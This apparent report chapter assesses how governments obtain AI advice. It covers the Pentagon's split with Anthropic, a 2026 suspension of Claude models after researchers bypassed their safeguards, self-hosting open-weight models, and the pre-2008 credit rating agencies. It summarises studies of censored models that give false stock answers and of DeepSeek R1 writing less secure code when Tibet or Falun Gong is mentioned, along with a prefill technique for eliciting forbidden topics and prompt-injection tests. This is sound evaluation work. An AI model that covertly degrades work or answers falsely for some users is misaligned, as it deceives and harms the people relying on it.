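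The courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*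 that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon looked for replacements. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These agreements do not amount to eight independent advisers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and a model running on their computers may have been developed by another company on the list. On August 31, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

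Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10 (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said that users of Maven, Palantir's military data system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. He also said that relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because the leading developer changes so often.

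Michael's reason supports having access to whichever model is currently best. It doesn't require anyone to compare answers, and the Pentagon's announcements describe no procedure for doing so, so a busy user may just pick a favourite. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that access to several models lets users compare responses and learn that the systems behave differently. She added that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines.

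One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule doesn't require them to use a second developer's model. Another official complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, so anyone who wanted to compare three models would have to paste the question into each by hand.

### Civilian purchasing rules

Civilian agencies buy AI under rules that deal mainly with their ability to change vendors. M-25-22, a memo from the White House budget office in April 2025, requires agencies to guard against vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes so expensive that the customer stays. Agencies must seek contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, knowledge transfer from the vendor, and clear pricing. These terms help keep advice available if a vendor fails or raises its prices, but they do not require an agency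 to consult more than one adviser at a time.

A second set of rules covers the models' answers. In July 2025, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

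The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, wants to add AI terms to its contracts. It revised an early draft after complaints, and the new version had drawn more than 75 comments by August 2026 (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The main dispute is over who must comply when the seller did not make the model. The draft would require contractors to pass some duties on to the model's publisher. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open-weight model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Nvidia argued that such a publisher couldn't comply, so the clause would exclude its models. Palantir objected to the alternative of holding platform companies responsible for models they don't control, and urged the GSA to withdraw the rule.

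A coalition of contractors also said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality, stop a developer's staff from reviewing content, or force developers to disclose as many intermediate steps as the clause requires. Companies complained that the "unbiased AI principles" were vague, and some warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA contracts. All of these commenters have money at stake. Nvidia sells processors to people who run open-weight models, and Palantir sells the kind of platform the clause would regulate. Still, if Nvidia reads the clause correctly, the clause would exclude the models that an agency can most easily run without their developers' involvement.

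### How one buyer can make its advisers alike

A large customer's conditions can reduce the differences between advisers, most directly by determining which developers remain suppliers. Every company on the Pentagon's May list accepted "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon dropped the developer that held out for narrower terms. Accepting a contract term doesn't determine how a model answers questions, so the remaining models may still disagree about surveillance or autonomous weapons. But if a developer's policies influence how it trains its models, the Pentagon has removed the adviser most likely to object on those subjects.

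The remaining vendors also learn what could get them excluded. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of where they stand. That uncertainty gives competing vendors the same reason to avoid anything that might count as a risk.

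Conditions on the answers themselves make the models even more alike, because every vendor adjusts its model to the same standard. Suppose three models' forecasts of a policy's benefits are too high by 10 points, too high by 4 and too low by 2. Their average is 4 points too high, and an official can tell from the 12-point spread that some of the forecasts are wrong. The buyer then requires all three to match its own idea of a neutral forecast, which happens to be 5 points too high. All three forecasts, and therefore their average, are now 5 points too high, and the official no longer sees any disagreement that would suggest an error.

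The standard might also correct a shared slant that comparing the models would not reveal. The surveys of Americans described earlier found that nearly all the leading models seemed to favour Democratic views. Agencies could test whether the standard makes models agree more by giving the government and commercial versions of each model the same past decisions. If the government versions agree with one another much more often than the commercial versions do, the buyer has caused some of that agreement. No such comparison appears to have been published.

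A platform's shared instructions can have the same effect even without a rule about content. Government-specific versions make this harder to notice because officials may never see how the ordinary versions would have answered.

### The June 2026 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

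On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Its other models remained available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

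Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the legal basis was probably a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used that power for chip shipments to China, but never so broadly. Because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, some observers suspected that the government had singled it out.

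Anthropic argued that the danger was minor because, in its tests, older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. This is the company's own account, and it had an incentive to play down the problem. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

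On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1, nearly 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

Fable 5 behaved differently after its return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and that Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes some users' complaints about restricted coding and refusals on basic biology. A ministry that had tested Fable 5 on its own past cases before June 12 would have needed to repeat the tests in July.

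Continuity depended on the kind of backup a customer had. A copy of the same model from another vendor did not help, because every vendor lost the model at the same time. An older model from the same developer would have kept working, though it is a poor choice for catching that developer's errors. The order arrived on a Friday evening without notice, so only a backup that was already approved and connected would have helped that weekend.

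Having a second American developer offered less protection than it seemed to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI's older models remained on sale, so nobody lost all American AI. But for a time the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were under US government restrictions, so a customer who wanted the best available adviser could not avoid the restrictions by switching between the two companies.

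The US government is also becoming more involved before models are released. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. In August, the deputy director of the National Security Agency said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models under a voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outside testing could catch dangerous faults that a developer missed, but it also means that one set of officials can ask for changes to every leading American model.

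### Other governments

The suspension affected foreign governments differently because they have no say in Washington's decisions. In Britain, it led to calls for "AI sovereignty" and less reliance on American technology, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026). On July 7, a House of Commons committee cited the limits on both companies' models and warned that Britain might be unable to depend on its allies for important technology, eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reported.

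A British department that spread its AI tools among four American developers would be better protected against one company's bankruptcy, price rises or biases, but not against an order that covered all four. Adding a European model such as Mistral's would bring in a developer under a second legal authority. Some governments have responded to this kind of risk by looking at self-hosting.

Australia has focused on a shared platform, GovAI, run by the Department of Finance. Agencies can build and host AI tools there instead of each setting up its own platform, which spares dozens of them from repeating the same security work. It also means that they all reach the platform's models through one administrator. Even when officials can choose among several models, they may not consult more than one.

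### What firms do

In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Companies used several models mainly because different models did better at different tasks, but also to avoid lock-in. Andreessen Horowitz holds stakes in AI developers, and a sample of 100 executives at large companies is weak evidence about business in general. The survey also counted models rather than developers, so the 37% could include a company that used five OpenAI models.

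If the executives described their reasons accurately, most of these firms divide their work among models. One model may write code while another answers customers, so each question still gets a single answer. Perplexity and Microsoft sell councils that give the same question to two or three models, but there are no good public figures on how many firms use them for important decisions.

### Four designs compared

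These arrangements combine four basic designs.

| Design | What happens to a question | Main burden | Which vendors see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract with a backup | The main adviser answers | Keeping an idle system approved and tested | The main one |
| Platform with many models | The user picks an adviser | Approving every model | The platform's operator and usually the chosen vendor |
| Routing by task | A program picks an adviser | Building and checking the router | The router's operator and the chosen vendor |
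| Parallel consultation | Every adviser answers | Reading and comparing the answers | All of them |

A backup is the cheapest protection against a cut-off if the customer keeps it ready. The Pentagon had no backup ready and needed new agreements for its classified networks. About six months after the designation, roughly a tenth of the work still had to move. A customer can shorten such a delay by running part of its ordinary work on the backup every month. A backup does not catch errors while it is idle.

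The largest burden of a multi-vendor platform comes before anyone uses it. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT only after months of security testing. Almost nine months passed between the launch of GenAI.mil and the arrival of its second and third developers, though negotiations may explain some of the delay. Licences can be the smallest part of the bill. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1, although such introductory prices don't last.

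Routing can save money by sending easy questions to cheap models. But it gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the router's rules, because they decide which developer answers questions about, say, competition policy. The user may not know which model replied. If a router sends all questions on one subject to the same developer, that developer's slant on the subject goes unchallenged, even if the customer pays several other vendors.

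Parallel consultation also exposes more questions in a breach than routing does. Suppose a ministry uses three vendors, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a breach that reveals every question it has received. The chance of at least one breach in a year is about 3% either way, but a single breach reveals all the questions under parallel consultation and only a third of them under routing that divides them equally. A government can reduce this risk by running the models inside its own secure network, which is one reason approval takes so long.

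The fees for consulting several advisers are often small compared with the cost of the staff time spent reading their answers. Suppose a department puts 200 questions a year to three advisers, each answer costs $5, and an official paid $100 an hour spends an hour reading each one. Compared with using one adviser, the extra answers cost $2,000 and the extra reading costs $40,000. If the department consults all three only for its 20 most important decisions, the total extra cost falls to $4,200, plus the cost of approving the two additional vendors. A department that already has a platform has paid most of that approval cost, and would mainly need a rule about which decisions require a second developer's answer.

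## Running open-weight models on one's own computers

A commercial developer can read the questions a ministry sends to its model, replace the model without notice, add instructions the ministry never sees, and switch the service off. It can do none of these things if the ministry self-hosts, because the ministry then runs its own copy of the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the provider receives no data and can no longer change the model or shut it down. An order like the American one in June 2026 might keep a ministry from getting the next version, but the copy already on its disks would still run.

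Self-hosting also removes any filters that the developer runs alongside the model. DeepSeek's official app checks questions and answers on the company's servers and cuts off or overwrites politically sensitive replies, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Such filters can make a large difference. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put 10,030 questions on politically sensitive Chinese subjects to QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Run locally, the model clearly refused only 13, but it was much stricter on its official website.

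A government can also run a model on rented computers. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on their own cloud servers instead of using the service of its developer, Z.ai. This setup doesn't involve the developer, but the cloud company still controls the machines, so secrets are less protected and access is easier to cut off than when the government owns the computers.

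### What stays in the model

A downloaded model keeps the slants and omissions it learned in training. Naseh and colleagues built their set of 10,030 questions by keeping only those that DeepSeek's R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful, so R1's censorship rate on that set was 100% by design. For a fairer test, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of those subjects.

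Only 2.7% of the censored answers in the main set were refusals, so a principal who looked only for refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship. The other censored answers were confident stock statements, such as the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times.

In other tests, the team saw no censorship when it gave R1 sensitive articles to summarise or translate, though all the articles were in English. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 censored about 13% of the questions that R1 censored, and QwQ-32B censored almost none of them. Even two models from one developer can differ this much, so a ministry has to test the particular model it plans to run.

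A censored model often still contains the facts missing from its answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often gave false answers about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally gave correct ones. Showing the models examples of truthful answers made them more honest, as did training them on honest answers about unrelated subjects. No technique removed all the falsehoods. But when asked whether its own answers were true, a censored model spotted the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Anyone who uses such a model can easily run this check. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong, so their results don't show how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

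Testers can look for censorship of well-known subjects relatively easily because they know what to ask. Both testing and inspection of a model's parameters can miss a hidden behaviour learned in training.

### Retraining DeepSeek R1

In 2025 Perplexity AI retrained R1 to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It reports on its *R1 1776* page that it tested the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions to make sure it was "uncensored", and found it as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

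Naseh and colleagues confirmed that R1 1776 no longer refused or gave stock answers to any of their 10,030 questions, but its answers were not necessarily accurate. The team compared them with answers from the original R1, whose censorship they had bypassed by supplying the first few words of its reasoning. On a sample of 600 questions, one OpenAI model judged the original more accurate 58% of the time and another 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The percentages are rough because AI judges also make mistakes, but they show that a model that has stopped refusing questions can invent answers to them.

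A second problem appeared when people compressed the model. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory a model needs, and operators often do this to save money. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the uncompressed copy did not refuse. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model during development but was running the compressed one in its own service. The company fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

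Rager and colleagues found this because their program searches for forbidden topics instead of working through a fixed list of questions. It writes the start of the model's answer, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and lets the model continue. It then uses each topic the model names to search for more, and checks separately whether the model refuses to discuss them. On a model whose safety training data was public, the program found 31 of the 36 topics that the developer had taught the model to refuse. The program looks only for refusals, so it would miss a false answer.

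### Sensitive words in unrelated work

A slant can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the security company CrowdStrike tested the full R1 directly from its published files. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent each combination five times. Another AI model scored the code. A person checked 85 of the responses and found the scorer 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

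With no sensitive words in the instructions, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. R1 wrote 250 programs for each of the 121 descriptions, so 68 of the Tibet programs were vulnerable where about 48 would be expected. With that many descriptions, one could show a gap this large by chance. The broader pattern is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task.

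CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to do this on purpose. It tentatively suggests that training R1 to follow the party line also led the model to associate these names with something bad, which then affected its output.

The company also tested a small version of R1 built on Meta's Llama and found that its biases were often even stronger. Naseh and colleagues had found that the same version censored only 0.15% of their questions. So a model may talk freely about Tibet and still do worse work for a Tibetan customer. In policy advice, such a model might write a careless risk assessment for a Taiwanese supplier, which a test of political answers would not catch. A principal could check for this bias by giving the model the same file several times with only the country changed.

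### The candidates at the end of 2026

Chinese models lead among open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap to the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

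Other measurements give larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, and CAISI found similar or longer gaps for two Chinese models.

| Measured or published | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
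| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. GLM-5.2 fits that pattern. It scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, but on an unpublished programming test it scored 41.7% to Opus's 60.7%. A ministry that tests models on its own past decisions is also using a private test, so it should expect the larger gap.

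For many questions, a model that far behind is still good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. A ministry that was happy with advice from Claude Fable 5.1 in September has little reason to reject a model of about the same overall ability in December.

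A weaker adviser is most clearly worth using when a question is too secret to send to any vendor, because the alternative is no AI advice at all. It is also worth having if it makes different mistakes from the stronger models. The error correlation of 0.07 reported earlier between a leading model and an open-weight one is encouraging, though it comes from a single kind of task. A weaker adviser is less useful on questions that need the newest abilities, such as finding flaws in software, or if its developer trained it on the outputs of the model it is supposed to check.

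American open-weight models avoid the slants of Chinese models but may share those of the American commercial advisers already on the panel. France's Mistral also publishes open-weight models, so a principal can consider one from a third jurisdiction.

A public consortium trained Switzerland's Apertus model on public supercomputers and released its training data and code as well as its parameters, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By contrast, none of the 16 prominent open releases Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its data. Researchers can search Apertus's training text to see whether an event is missing or one source dominates, instead of guessing from the model's answers. Because its makers have no AI business to protect, Apertus is also a sensible adviser to add on questions about regulating AI companies, even if it is much weaker than Kimi. Public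 funders have their own interests, though, and a foreign finance ministry might not want a Swiss public model as its only adviser on banking secrecy.

### What it costs

The main requirement is memory. At 8 bits per parameter, a model needs about one gigabyte for every billion parameters, plus room for the text being processed. Inkling, an American open-weight model from Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. It would fit on one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together have about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. The prices below are assumed round figures, not sellers' quotes.

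| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $500,000, replaced after four years | $125,000 |
| Electricity | 15 kilowatts including cooling, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $20,000 |
| Staff | One full-time engineer | $200,000 |
| Total | | $345,000 |

A department with 200 questions a year would pay $1,725 per answer, compared with the $5 assumed earlier for a commercial model. The two options would cost the same at 69,000 questions a year. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need three such servers, which would raise the total to about $635,000. Heavier compression would reduce that total but could change the model's behaviour, as it did with R1 1776.

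Several departments can share a server, or a department can rent one as needed. At $40 an hour, 100 hours of use would cost $4,000 plus staff time. For a government that already employs suitable engineers, this expense is small compared with what is at stake in the decisions. A small firm would probably do better with a second commercial vendor unless its questions are very sensitive.

### Fixing, testing and updating the model

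To keep a model's version unchanged, the operator keeps the original files and records a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to them. The operator must also keep the compression, software settings and standing instructions the same, because each can affect the answers. In the test of GLM-5.2, leaving out one instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics lowered scores by 5–10%.

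CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published test scores. This is a good way to catch a faulty installation, but matching scores in mathematics and science would not have exposed the refusals in the compressed R1 1776. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model thoroughly in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. For an adviser, that means testing the compressed copy on past decisions, using the instructions it will have in practice.

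Another risk is that someone can plant instructions for the model in outside documents. None of the publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2, but an automated search for new ones had more success against it than against closed American models.

A fixed model also lacks information about anything that happened after its training data ends, so the operator has to supply recent documents or connect it to a search tool. Searching an internal archive keeps the questions private, whereas using a public search engine would reveal some of what the ministry is asking about. The model's reasoning also stays the same while newer models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published it on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Moving to a newer model means repeating the tests, so replacing it every six or twelve months may be a reasonable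 compromise.

### A check on the developers, or a new master

A self-hosted adviser gives the principal a fixed model to compare the commercial ones with, even if it isn't the better adviser. Suppose a ministry puts the same 50 old questions to all its advisers every month. If a commercial model's answers on AI liability start to shift while the fixed model's stay the same, the ministry knows that the commercial service has changed and can ask why.

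The objection is that self-hosting replaces the developer's influence with that of whoever configures the model. That person writes the instructions, chooses which documents the model can search and may retrain it. An official who wants a new airport could tell the model to treat growth in air travel as settled, and the minister would receive a forecast that favours the airport and appears independent. Millions of users might notice a fault in a popular commercial model, as they did with Grok, but a ministry's private version may have a few dozen users, all of whom work for the person who benefits from the slant.

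Retraining a model gives the operator still more influence, even when the aim is neutrality. Perplexity had to decide what an uncensored answer about Taiwan should contain. A government that retrains a model on its own policy papers may end up with an adviser that agrees with existing policy. The operator can reduce this danger by keeping an unaltered copy and asking both versions important questions. People who want a particular decision should not write the adviser's instructions.

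Open weights also make an outside audit possible. If the ministry records the version, settings, instructions and documents it used, an auditor can run the same question many times on a separately downloaded copy and see whether the advice the minister received was typical. With a commercial model, the auditor depends on the developer to keep the old version available. But if the ministry has retrained its open-weight model, the auditor also needs the retrained copy, which the ministry could refuse to hand over.

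## Credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis

Advocates of AI panels recommend getting opinions from rival private companies, each with a reputation to lose. Investors who bought American mortgage securities before 2008 already had such opinions, from credit rating agencies. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond and publish the judgment as a grade, from AAA for the safest bonds down to D for default. Bonds graded below BBB− are called "junk". Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had long dominated the business, and Fitch grew into a serious third competitor from the late 1990s. All three gave AAA grades to huge numbers of mortgage securities, and by early 2010 most of the AAA mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 had been downgraded to junk.

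### How BBB debt became AAA debt

A bank would buy several thousand home loans, pool them and sell claims on the borrowers' payments, divided into layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche were paid first, and losses fell on the bottom tranche first. If the top tranche covered 80% of the pool, its holders lost nothing until the pool had lost more than 20% of its value. The top tranche could therefore be much safer than the average loan in the pool.

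The lower tranches, with grades such as BBB, were harder to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report to the US government, explains that banks solved this by pooling BBB tranches from many securities and dividing the pool into new tranches. They called the result a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The agencies typically graded 70–80% of a CDO as AAA, even though it consisted mainly of debt they had graded much lower.

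The top grade depended on the assumption that the BBB tranches would not all fail together. In a CDO that holds 100 of them, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, the top tranche might lose money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. If a single event, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, makes them all fail together, the chance is 1 in 20. The agencies believed they were close to the independent case. A principal who treats several similar AI models as independent advisers makes the same mistake.

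### The downgrades

The agencies' record looked excellent until very late. S&P calculated that only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had first graded AAA had defaulted by mid-September 2007, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a two-year Senate investigation. By then the downgrades had already begun. On July 10, Moody's downgraded 399 securities backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and S&P announced that it was reviewing 612. Two days later, S&P downgraded 498 of those. The Senate investigators found no meaningful records from the time explaining why the two companies acted when they did. An investor who used one agency to check the other got almost no warning, because both had rated these kinds of securities too highly and both issued large downgrades in the same week.

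The investigators' table shows how much of the original AAA debt had been downgraded to junk by February 2010. "Alt-A" loans required little or no proof of income.

| Year issued | Prime loans, fixed rate | Alt-A loans, adjustable rate | Subprime loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 81% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 98% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 96% | 91% |

*Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) states that more than 90% of the mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk, though the full report applies that figure only to subprime securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 73% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were junk by April 2010.

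A security can be downgraded to junk without defaulting. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later calculated that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The CDOs did far worse. In one case from the Senate report, Moody's and S&P gave AAA grades to parts of a $1.5 billion CDO in April 2007, and those parts were worthless by the end of 2008.

### Payment by the issuer

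The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the issuer (the company or bank that sells the bond), partly because cheap photocopying let investors share ratings for free. By the 2000s an agency could earn up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a CDO. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and the Senate subcommittee traced most of the increase to complex products like these.

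Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, testified to Senate investigators that a manager told him banks considered him difficult because he made too many comments on their documents, and asked him why he shouldn't be fired. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, someone at the company emailed managers to ask whether they should worry that it was rating only 94% of new CDOs instead of 98%.

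Yet issuers had paid for ratings for three decades without a comparable disaster. A 2003 study by Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison found that, between 1997 and 2002, Moody's and S&P's concern for their reputations outweighed any conflict of interest. The payment system became more dangerous when a few large banks started bringing the agencies many lucrative deals and could take the next one to another agency. The remedy for this cause is to have someone other than the issuer pay, or at least to stop the issuer from using the fee as a threat.

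### Issuers that choose the most favourable rating

Ratings from honest agencies can still mislead if the issuer chooses which ratings to publish. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) showed that this "ratings shopping" gets worse as products become more complex, because the agencies' ratings then differ more and the issuer has a wider range to choose from.

Suppose each rating agency's errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grade. If a bank gets three ratings and publishes the two highest, the average that investors see is about 0.4 grades too high. If it gets five and publishes the two highest, the average is about 0.8 grades too high. If the agencies always made identical errors, the bank would gain nothing by choosing among them. Independence between agencies therefore helps investors who see every rating, but it increases the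 bias for investors who see only the ratings the bank selects.

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) also considered the agencies' own incentives. In their model, an agency is more likely to inflate its ratings when more investors take them at face value, and competition can make investors worse off because it gives issuers more opportunities to shop for favorable ratings.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found some evidence of ratings shopping in the CDO market. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded than tranches with several ratings, and their downgrades were more severe. The missing opinion was a warning sign, like the unpublished safety tests in Milgrom and Roberts' theory. However, most CDOs had at least two ratings, so shopping for a single friendly agency cannot explain most of the failures. The remedy for shopping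 is to prevent issuers from choosing the agency or to require them to publish every opinion they obtain.

### Shared models and shared data

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that when two agencies rated a CDO, their views "tended to be in sync". Sales pressure might explain that, but Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS made the same mistake with their own money at risk. They kept large amounts of the supposedly safest CDO tranches and suffered some of the greatest losses. They would hardly have kept them if they had known the ratings were wrong.

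The agencies, banks and investors had all learned from much the same history. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, so modern records of mortgage defaults did not cover such a fall, which was the event that mattered most. A second agency that studied the same records would have had the same gap in its knowledge. Securities backed by prime loans were also downgraded, which suggests that the agencies misjudged house prices and the wider economy as well as the quality of subprime borrowers.

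In the 1990s, the market had a more independent check. Companies that insured mortgage securities against loss analysed the loans themselves, because they would have to pay if the loans failed. By the mid-2000s, CDO managers had largely replaced the investors who relied on those insurers. One manager, Wing Chau, told the commission that he had trusted the agencies because their ratings were so stable and consistent.

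Sales pressure and poor models also reinforced each other. An S&P employee wrote in September 2006 that a colleague was seeing loan losses as high as 40–50%, but that publishing the data might be too explosive. S&P also delayed tougher criteria to protect its market share. Changing who paid for ratings might therefore have led agencies to adopt a better model sooner, but it would not have supplied the missing historical data. To make up for that gap, investors needed an adviser that used different evidence, such as an inspection of individual loans, or that asked what would happen if house prices fell everywhere.

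### Rules that made ratings compulsory

Many pension funds and money-market funds could hold only highly rated bonds, and banks and insurers could keep less capital in reserve against them. These buyers needed the AAA grade whether or not it was informative. The rules also made the collapse worse, because a downgrade forced some holders to sell at the same time.

One remedy is to stop requiring ratings, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed American regulators to do. Kurlat and Veldkamp warn in *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information* (2011) that the market may then produce too little information. An issuer might not pay for a rating if it expects some investors to buy the bond anyway, and an investor might not pay if market prices already reveal part of what better-informed investors know.

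### What happened when Fitch grew

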